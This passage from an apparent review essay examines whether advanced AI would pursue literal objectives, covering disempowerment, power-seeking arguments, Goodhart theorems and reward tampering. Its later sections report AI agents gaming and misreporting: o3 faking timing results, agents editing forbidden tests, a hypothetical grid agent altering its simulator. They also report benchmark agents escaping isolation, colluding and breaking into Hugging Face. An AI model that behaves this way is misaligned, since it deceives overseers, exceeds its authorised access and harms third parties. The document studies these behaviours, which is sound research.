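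Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to weaken people's defences in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying against restrictions. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. People might stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because machines could use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent this.

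Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only the kind of feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and many historical trends have reversed. He thinks it is implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He still expects major social conflict, some of it set off by the mere expectation of powerful AI, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

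Opposition is likely, but it also needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so strikes become less effective as machines take over more jobs. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England, failed, and such movements have usually only delayed automation. One small exception is New Jersey, where a law inspired by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if people resist early.

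If every system faithfully does what some person means, that person can still tell it to stop. The systems' owners would then keep the power to reverse gradual disempowerment, though each might be afraid to use it alone. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that AI work may become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, and that some systems may effectively own themselves. But a system that owns itself no longer has an instructor to be faithful to. With faithful systems alone, gradual disempowerment convincingly explains how most people could lose their influence, but less convincingly how everyone could lose it permanently.

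### Catastrophes caused by the optimiser itself

Defenders of the literalness premise can answer that all of these are failures of people and institutions. Tyrants, reckless ministries and arms races existed long before computers, and any powerful technology makes them more dangerous. In the stories about smileys and paperclips, the machine's own objective causes the disaster. The defenders can therefore fall back on a narrower claim, that a catastrophe caused by the optimiser itself requires a literal optimiser.

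The distinction is sensible, partly because the remedies differ. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that solving the technical alignment problem would remove only one of their five dangers. The others also require treaties, laws and stronger institutions, which take time to build. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish between harm that an AI system drives, harm that it enables a person to do, and harm that arises from how people, organisations and machines interact, although they stress that these categories overlap.

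The narrower claim covers only catastrophes that begin when a system departs from what its instructors meant. It gives no reason to expect safety from a powerful optimiser that belongs to a tyrant, or from thousands of them serving rival armies. Critics who retreat to this claim therefore give up much of their original argument, which was supposed to show that sufficiently intelligent machines would be safe.

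The narrower claim is not obviously true either. A system that departs from what its instructors meant may be pursuing something that nobody wrote down or rewarded, as the CoinRun agent did. Calling every such departure "literal" would make the claim true by definition.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) covers only catastrophes that begin when a system departs from what was intended, but it does not assume that the system takes its instructions literally. It considers systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and can outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The argument has six premises. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive enough to use. Some of those in use will seek power in unintended ways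 because of problems with their objectives, their power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

The words "unintended" and "problems with their objectives" exclude a coup that someone orders. Carlsmith says that his is not the only version of the worry about AI.

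### Would a faithful agent gather power?

Carlsmith expects machines to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. *Rogue AIs* illustrates this with Russell's example of a robot that has a reason to protect itself because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone destroys it. This reason should carry little weight with a faithful robot, which would take into account that the person who asked for coffee did not want a machine that fights to stay switched on.

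Bigger tasks are more worrying. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a research project with the computers it has and 90 per cent with more. An agent that cares only about finishing will take the extra computers if doing so has no downside for it. A faithful agent will also consider whether the project's owner would object, and may leave them alone even if she would never find out. But it will take them if she has told it to obtain whatever it needs. *Rogue AIs* argues that power-seeking is most likely when people give agents ambitious goals and little supervision, and that some people will do this maliciously.

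In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to the idea that power-seeking would go as far as catastrophe. He separates three increasingly strong claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

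He finds that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not establish the strongest claim. Some concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown rather than seeking power. Many describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation, and assume almost nothing about their designers' judgement. Some of the threats they describe may have simple technical fixes. He also revives the objection, made by Loosemore and by Müller and Cannon, that the agents are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to respond to reasons against doing so.

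One of the models he criticises, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions and has an agent move resources between them to maximise its total utility. The agent is willing to strip the resources from any region whose condition does not affect its utility. Russell made the same point about variables that an objective leaves out. A faithful agent would leave a region alone if the agent's instructor cared about the people living there.

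Cappelen and colleagues accept that an agent that desires power might stop short of destruction, since it may also care somewhat about others. They reply that the danger would grow if people treated AI systems harshly, by constantly replacing them and frustrating their goals. Such treatment matters less for a faithful agent, which would let its instructor replace it if the instructor wanted to.

Thorstad's objections are therefore strong against the idea that a faithful agent would seize power on its own initiative. But his own scruples stop him from robbing a bank, whereas a faithful agent would rob one if its instructor would. Competition could favour unscrupulous instructors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that systems that do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could threaten catastrophe even when the systems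 are aligned. Sienicki and Sienicki note that legal liability and the advantages of reliable systems can favour restraint, so the outcome depends partly on whether customers and governments reward it.

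## What the mathematical results assume about meaning

Several researchers have turned the stories about literal optimisers into theorems that give exact conditions under which optimising a proxy ends badly. Most of these are versions of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People can cause this as easily as machines. If a hospital earns bonuses for short waiting lists, its managers can shorten them by treating patients faster or by making the lists harder to join.

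The theorems are good evidence that a literal optimiser can cause a disaster. They don't show that an intelligent system would be a literal optimiser, because they assume that its objective takes no account of what people meant. That assumption enters each result at a different point.

### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. She gives a robot a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the resources allow.

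The simplest case has two attributes, a and b, and a budget of a + b = 10. The person's true value is ln(a) + ln(b), so a small increase in either attribute matters most when she has little of it. The proxy counts only a, and the robot starts with a = 1 and b = 9.

| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The robot helps at first because she had too little of a. Past the midpoint, each unit it adds to a is worth less to her than the unit of b it takes away, and her losses grow without limit as b approaches zero. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.99 while the true value falls by 4.50.

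Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Optimising this pair, or any other pair of the four, improved the overall outcome for a while and then made it worse.

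Two conditions together guarantee this outcome for every incomplete proxy. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either beyond the budget or bad for her. Formally, for every number u, the set of states that are within the budget and worth at least u to her must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. The second is that a neglected attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, the robot eventually pushes her utility below any given level, whatever algorithm it uses.

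Neither condition always holds. If her true value were simply a + b, every way of dividing the budget would be worth 10, and the robot would do no harm. If b could not fall below 1, she would never end up with less than 2.20.

The robot disregards meaning by definition, since it "has no inherent connection to the human's utility function". It may know exactly how much the human values b, but b is not an input to its objective. The theorem therefore doesn't need the stupid machine that critics complain about. But it doesn't apply to an objective such as "whatever she values", which depends on all L attributes.

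### Changing the proxy along the way

A literal optimiser can also be safe under the right restrictions. Suppose the robot must leave every attribute outside its proxy unchanged. If it starts with a = 2, b = 5 and three units of the budget unspent, it can only spend those units on a, which raises the true value from 2.30 to 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is hard to do in practice, because the robot would have to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed.

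Another remedy is for the person to check the robot at regular intervals and either replace its proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot is wasteful, since it might destroy a huge amount of b for a tiny gain in a before she can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces one attribute only when doing so increases another. They prove that she then gains, at least for a while, if the proxy counts the attributes she currently cares about most.

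At a = 2 and b = 8, for example, a little more of a is worth four times as much to her as the same amount of b, so she should choose a. The true value rises from 2.77 to 3.22 at the midpoint, where she should stop the robot. If she next looks when it has reached (8, 2), the gain is gone, and at (9, 1) she is worse off than when she started. The robot therefore has to work slowly relative to her reaction time.

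In this arrangement, the person keeps the proxy in line with what she means, so the robot doesn't need to understand her. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, the robot must not interfere when she changes the proxy. A robot that maximises only a has a reason to interfere, because it can get almost 10 units of a if she never stops it but only 5 if she stops it at the midpoint.

People also work with incomplete objectives. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a proxy to a contract, which never covers every situation. A contract for a new kitchen may not mention the neighbour's wall, but a builder who knocks it down to save time can't defend himself by pointing to the omission. Laws and customs outside the contract fill the gap. The paper proposes research into AI that can connect its instructions to laws and customs like these, as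 people do. Such a system would take account of what its instructions meant, which a fixed proxy leaves out.

However, updating the proxy is not a complete solution. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that the updating process can itself become a target. If people keep correcting a system according to whether they approve of its behaviour, its long-term objective is in effect to maximise their approval. That objective stays fixed even though the proxy changes, and a powerful system could pursue it by influencing those people.

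### How much a safe proxy has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes a proxy would need to be safe. They consider only objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist, and exclude those that score actions directly, such as objectives used to train a system to imitate people.

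In their model, a designer has a true reward function, r*, that gives every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy, r̂, learns everything about its environment, and then carries out the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. "Contemporary value" is the best the designer can expect from an agent that knows nothing about the environment or her wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but too incompetent to do much damage. "Primordial value" is the best she can expect from a superintelligent agent whose goal has nothing to do with hers, such as a random function from camera images to rewards. That agent would rearrange the world to suit the function, and little that she cared about would probably survive.

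Performance is catastrophic if the true reward she can expect falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these baselines. This definition does not require extinction or a permanent loss of control. If the threshold is set at contemporary value, even an agent that leaves people slightly worse off than the useless robot would count as catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues' example of a real danger is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. This keeps the score high but risks a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out this trick once she knew about it, but the researchers think there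 are too many such tricks to list in advance.

Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. A designer who sends a message of fixed length cannot make it shorter than this. V† is the safety threshold. The baseline term q is primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that an agent with an unrelated goal would produce. To find p, called attainability, take each outcome and ask how likely a fully informed agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaging over possible environments. The highest of these probabilities is p. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

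D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound using a simplified case. Suppose every outcome has a reward of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and one in 100 is good. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and will choose the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so to achieve an expected reward of 0.5, her proxy must rank a good outcome first in about half the groups.

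A random proxy does this in one group out of 100. Raising that proportion from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 2.33 bits per group. For a million groups, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes.

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless call the requirement prohibitive. An outcome in their coding example is a full record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that attainability might multiply this by millions or billions. Such totals require a baseline q far below 0.01, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. With q = 10^−100 and the same attainability, the bound is still only about 21 megabytes. For D alone to reach a terabyte, q would need nearly five trillion zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit.

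A baseline that small makes sense if the outcomes available to the agent are like random strings of data, which would almost never record a world with living people in it. It is harder to justify if every outcome is a physically possible future of the earth. Suppose a superintelligence with a random goal produced a reward of 1 in one future out of every billion and 0 in the rest. Then q would be about 0.000016, and the bound would be about 870 kilobytes at an attainability of one in a million.

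These figures are minimums, so a proxy that contains more information may still be unsafe. But the figures show that the theorem alone doesn't make safe proxies impractical. The argument that they are impractical depends on the values of p and q, which nobody has measured.

### Information that the world already contains

The bound is so large partly because Marklund and colleagues assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment the agent learns about. This means the designer can't tailor the proxy to the outcomes that will turn out to be reachable, and the agent can't revise it after learning which ones are. The proxy therefore has to cover a million groups. If the designer could write it after the agent had identified the reachable group, the bound in the simplified case would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

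An objective that refers to intent would avoid this problem by using information that is already in the world. A note that reads "follow the instructions in the letter on the table" is short even if the letter is long. People have already written down many of their wishes, and the hospitals and fire exits they have built are evidence of others. The theorem excludes this kind of note because it assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be good until the designer's message distinguishes between them, and that the range of reachable outcomes gives no information about her wishes.

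The theorem assumes an agent that disregards what was meant. The agent knows its environment completely, which in reality would include its makers and how they would react to its plans, but nothing it learns can alter what it maximises. Marklund and colleagues stress that the danger in their model comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a disaster requires a machine that misunderstands people, but not to a critic who thinks that understanding people would change the machine's objective.

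Theorem 1 also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that people hate one outcome gives no information about how they value any other. Theorem 2 relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same reward, but rewards are independent across categories. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a category instead of one exact outcome.

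Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, at least in a world without chance. If similar outcomes are either all reachable or all unreachable, a category is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. This seems too pessimistic for broad categories. An agent is much more likely to be able to keep the lights on somehow than to produce one exact sequence of events in which they stay on. With the same threshold and baseline, the bound would be only 23 bits if the agent had a one in ten chance of reaching the easiest category.

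On the other hand, a category as broad as "the lights stay on" includes futures in which the agent has done something terrible, so the outcomes in it don't all deserve the same reward. Categories narrow enough to exclude those futures would be harder to reach. Even in Theorem 2, an agent that has learned that people object to one kind of poisoning can't infer that they probably object to the others.

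Much depends on whether the human text used to train language models counts as information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues count as information whatever the designer conveys to the agent to determine the proxy. One of their examples is a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between outcomes. Developers often build reward models from language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. If that text affects how the reward model scores outcomes, it is part of what the designer conveys, so the information it contains about people's wishes counts.

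Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, far more than 290 kilobytes but far less than a million terabytes. This is only an upper limit on what the text reveals about people's wishes, since train timetables and duplicate pages add length but reveal little. Text would also break the independence assumption, because people write about how the world works as well as what they want. A proxy built from text could concentrate on outcomes that are likely to be reachable.

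If the text improves only the agent's predictions, none of it counts as part of the proxy, because those predictions are part of what the agent knows about its environment. Applying the theorem therefore requires first deciding whether the text belongs to the proxy or to the agent's knowledge. That decision raises the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky over whether a model's understanding of human values helps to determine its goals, so the theorem can't settle that dispute.

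Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep updating its proxy as it works, so the designer wouldn't have to specify everything in advance. The agent could learn from her reactions to what it does, ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, or find evidence of her wishes in the environment. Assistance games formalise a similar idea. Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't cover an agent that updates its proxy, and the paper leaves to future work the question of when updating would avert a catastrophe.

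### Working out what a reward refers to

An agent that has to learn its goal faces another problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. People might send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that was. Cohen and colleagues find that the agent can never separate the reward message from what it refers to.

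Suppose a supervisor rewards an agent by pressing a button whenever it has cleaned a room. The evidence fits equally well whether the agent's goal is a clean room or a pressed button. The agent could try to find out which by pressing the button itself while the room is dirty. It would receive the reward but still not know, because if the goal is a clean room, the reward would have falsely indicated that the room was clean.

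An agent that takes both hypotheses seriously may therefore have reason to seize the button. Suppose cleaning without seizing the button is worth 0.9 under either hypothesis, because things sometimes go wrong. Cleaning and also seizing the button is worth 1 if the goal is a pressed button, but 0.88 if the goal is a clean room, because seizing the button diverts some effort from cleaning. The agent then does better by seizing the button if it gives the button hypothesis more than a one in six chance of being true.

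Those numbers are based on the assumption that the supervisor's objections don't matter. Suppose the agent understands that she wants a clean room and would hate to lose control of the button. On that hypothesis, seizing the button might be worth 0 instead of 0.88, and the agent would then have to be more than 90 per cent sure of the button hypothesis before seizing it.

Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that a sufficiently advanced agent trained by reinforcement learning would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen and colleagues say in the published abstract that their claim about ambiguity depends on "a few assumptions". Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely the agent considers each hypothesis at the start. Someone who receives a thank-you card doesn't conclude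 that she was supposed to be collecting cards, because she knows why people send them. An agent that knew as much about its supervisor might give the button hypothesis very little weight, though no later observation could rule it out.

This agent tries to work out what its reward means and may get it wrong, so it represents systems that learn from feedback better than a fixed proxy does. It could still count as a literal optimiser, as a machine in an assistance game does if its learning rule is faulty.

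Several designs might avoid the problem. An agent could plan only for the short term, imitate people, avoid risk, infer people's goals from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), or choose at random from a set of good plans instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Cohen and colleagues discuss all of these and have concerns about each. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers a more hopeful view, and describes agents that have no instrumental reason to tamper with their rewards. For example, a machine that judges every future plan by its current reward function gains nothing by planning to replace that function.

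### Optimising less than fully

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that finds the very best policy according to its proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that a less thorough agent can be useful. They start from a set of policies that all look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent then favours policies that the proxy scores highly, giving each policy π a probability proportional to

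exp(λ × the expected proxy reward of π)

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0, the agent chooses at random, and when λ is large, it almost always chooses the top-scoring policy.

Suppose there are 1,000 policies. Of these, 899 are ordinary, with a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 100 are good, with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.8. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it scores 2 but has a true value of −1. Choosing at random gives an average true value of 0.53. At λ = 2, the agent picks good policies much more often, and the average rises to 0.58. At λ = 3, it falls to 0.50, which is worse than choosing at random. At λ = 10, the agent almost always picks the disastrous policy, and the average is −0.99.

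Marklund and colleagues call their general result Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy and some positive amount of pressure do better than contemporary value, however few bits the designer can convey, provided there is a chance that some of the starting policies are better than others. This is reassuring in principle but of limited practical use, because the theorem gives no method for finding the right amount of pressure and the improvement could be tiny. Developers already limit pressure by keeping a language model close to its original version during later training or by stopping the training early.

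Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm. They rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the error in a proxy, which is the difference between its score and the true value. If true values range from 0 to 100 and no error is larger than 1, the top-scoring option must be nearly the best. If true values range only from 0 to 10 but errors can reach 1,000, the top-scoring option probably scores highest because of its error, and its true value could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

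The theorems make this precise by comparing how often extreme errors and extreme true values occur. If extreme true values are sufficiently more common, optimisation stays useful, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign Goodhart. As extreme errors become relatively more common, a higher score eventually stops indicating a higher true value, which is weak Goodhart. In strong Goodhart, pushing the score higher lowers the true value, as happened when b fell from 1 to 0.01.

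Maier and colleagues consider the strong version a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves out so much that its errors can grow in many ways. But the theorems they cite cover only particular families of probability distributions, and they say that nobody can measure how the errors of a real system are distributed. This uncertainty is a good reason to limit optimisation, as they recommend, but it is weaker evidence that developers should expect the strong version.

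Their other argument affects how all these theorems apply to trained systems. They call the belief that training produces a model with the best possible score on its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They think it is almost certainly false for any real model, even if the objective is exactly right. In an invented example, the best possible image classifier would misclassify 2 per cent of real cases. The best classifier that the chosen type of network can represent misclassifies 3 per cent. The network that best fits the developers' finite set of training images misclassifies 5 per cent. Training ends before it finds that network, and the final model misclassifies 6 per cent.

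Maier and colleagues call the gaps between these figures approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. They say that none can be negative, but optimisation error can be, since stopping early can make a model better on new cases. The total gap can't be negative, and in practice it will hardly ever be zero.

Estimation error matters most for a system's goals, because a limited set of examples can reward the wrong pattern, as it did for the CoinRun agent. A system with this fault doesn't maximise its formal objective, so we can't predict its behaviour directly from a theorem about an agent that does. It may be safer than the theorem suggests because it optimises less thoroughly, or it may pursue something that nobody specified. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they acknowledge that developers usually deploy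 models with frozen weights, and that these models don't explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective in use.

### What a more decisive model would need

The weak version of what Kovarik and colleagues call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation that takes. They don't commit even to the weak version. Someone could accept it and still expect real systems to be safe, if nothing people can build comes near the extreme.

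They ask what a mathematical model would need to include to test an argument for the weak version. Their example is someone who argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument, however accurate it is otherwise. Likewise, part of the argument for extinction is that concepts such as happiness and being alive are very hard to specify, and a model that supplies them as ready-made quantities can't test that claim. By that standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't test it, because community well-being is one of its numbers.

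An informative model must also let the agent take apart almost anything in its environment, include outcomes that represent human extinction, and offer the agent some way around its restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might build a second robot and send that one out, because the order applied only to the first. A robot would use this loophole only if it followed the wording of the order without caring why its makers drew the circle.

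Each of these features makes a model harder to solve, and the real world has all of them. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that the dynamics behind any extinction risk might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

Their method also applies to step 3 of the critics' argument, which says that a system that reasons well about what people mean would not pursue a goal regardless of that meaning. Testing this claim would require a model in which what an agent learns about people's meaning can change what it pursues, and a derivation of when that happens. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's objective changes only when a person replaces it, and in Marklund and colleagues' theorems, the objective never changes. Cohen and colleagues' agent does revise its idea of its goal, but only by inferring what best explains its rewards.

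## Whether current AI agents act on what they understand

Step 3 of the critics' argument is partly a claim about how real systems behave, and by 2026 researchers could test it on reasoning agents. These are language models trained to think in text before acting and able to use tools over many steps. Most can explain what an instruction is for, so researchers can compare what an agent understands with what it does, and check whether it keeps to its scope, the actions and targets that its instructions authorise.

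### Four explanations of the same act

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent alters the timer, so the score improves but the program is no faster. The agent may have thought the developer only wanted a lower number on the timer. Perhaps it could have worked out what she wanted but never considered the question. It may have believed it was only in a test, where nobody needs the program and finding a loophole counts as clever. Or it may have known she would object and done it anyway.

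Each explanation predicts different evidence:

| Explanation | Its answer when asked if she would approve | Its reasoning before the act | What should change its conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It misread the request | Yes | A mistaken account of the task | Clearer instructions |
| It didn't consider her intention | No, once someone asks | Nothing about what she wanted | A reminder of what she wants |
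| It believed it was only in a test | Yes, by the rules of a test | Remarks about a test or game | Convincing signs of real consequences |
| It knew and proceeded | No | An admission that she would object | Perhaps none of these |

Only the last explanation contradicts step 3 outright. An agent that misreads a request hasn't understood it, and one that thinks loopholes are allowed is still acting on what it takes people to mean. The agent that never considered the developer's wishes is a harder case, because it knew what they were but didn't use that knowledge. The critics say this shouldn't happen, but they could reply that a more capable agent would think to use what it knows.

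Sometimes an agent fails to do what people want because it isn't good enough at the task. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, gives the example of a chess program that keeps losing, which may be trying to win but be bad at chess.

Behaviour alone often can't show whether an agent misunderstood its situation or was pursuing a different goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small language model find its way to a goal square in a simple maze. In one version, the model needed a key to open a door. In another, the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. An observer could conclude that getting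 keys was one of its goals or that it hadn't registered the missing door.

### Cheating on programming tasks

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to find out whether a model knew it was cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. One task asked for fast code to run on a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that fetched the answer the scoring system had already worked out, without doing any calculation, and disabled part of the timing so that the code seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

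When METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said its actions matched what the user wanted, so misreading the user's intention may explain part of what METR saw. Another task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they had learned to break the rule or had forgotten it.

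The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the problem once somebody raised it, but not that it had done so before it acted, so they fit the second explanation as well as the fourth. METR got more informative evidence by adding different instructions to one task and running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. An agent that had misread the task or forgotten to consider the user's wishes should have changed its behaviour when told those wishes directly.

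METR also told o3 that the task would help scientists do research with real-world consequences, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. This is some evidence against the explanation that o3 cheated because it thought it was only in a test. But METR expected the scenario to look contrived to the model, and couldn't rule out that o3 would behave differently if it believed the stakes were high. The sample is also small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

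These were the tasks on which o3 cheated most. On HCAST, a broader set of METR's tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs, though it may have missed some. On RE-Bench, a harder set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. The model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may also have given it the idea. METR pays people to attempt the same tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one person who cheated in this way, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

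Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found a way to count cheating without judging each case. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written task. If the correct answer to a problem was 2, for example, an altered test might require 3. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any agent that passed must have broken its instructions.

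OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks that involved several files of real software and had one wrong test. When the tests also contradicted one another, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems with one wrong test.

It is hard to pass contradictory tests by accident. An agent that doesn't edit the tests has to write a program that returns different outputs for the same input, for instance by counting how many times the tests call it. GPT-5 and o3 used several such tricks. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade. So the agents probably did not misread their instructions in most of these cases.

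Other results in the same study give the critics more support. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a looser prompt and 1 per cent of the time with the strictest. The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent trying in good faith to follow the request might have chosen either. GPT-5 almost always complied once the prompt made clear which mattered more. Stricter wording had less effect on o3, whose rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent, and on the larger tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 to 54 per cent.

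Giving the agents a way to stop helped much more on those larger tasks. In the standard set-up, agents had a fixed number of turns and received an error report after every failed attempt, with no recognised way to obey the instruction to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a human and leave, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed far less. GPT-5 and o3 evidently had some tendency to do what people meant, but it was too weak to hold up when acting honestly looked like failing the task.

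METR (2026) met the problem again when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

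METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This rate doesn't measure how often Sol knew that a strategy was unwelcome, and METR thinks the wording of tasks affects it. But the result is evidence against the hope that cheating would fade as models became more capable. Zhong and colleagues had also found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

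### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be taking a test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified weakness to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other route would count. But the specified weakness can't be exploited in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, so those tasks were impossible.

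OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They reached private databases and private code.

METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that most of them were trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's early account, relayed by The Decoder, had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. The agents had already discovered how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. So they wanted to learn how to make a cheat look legitimate.

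METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. Many had more than one goal. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

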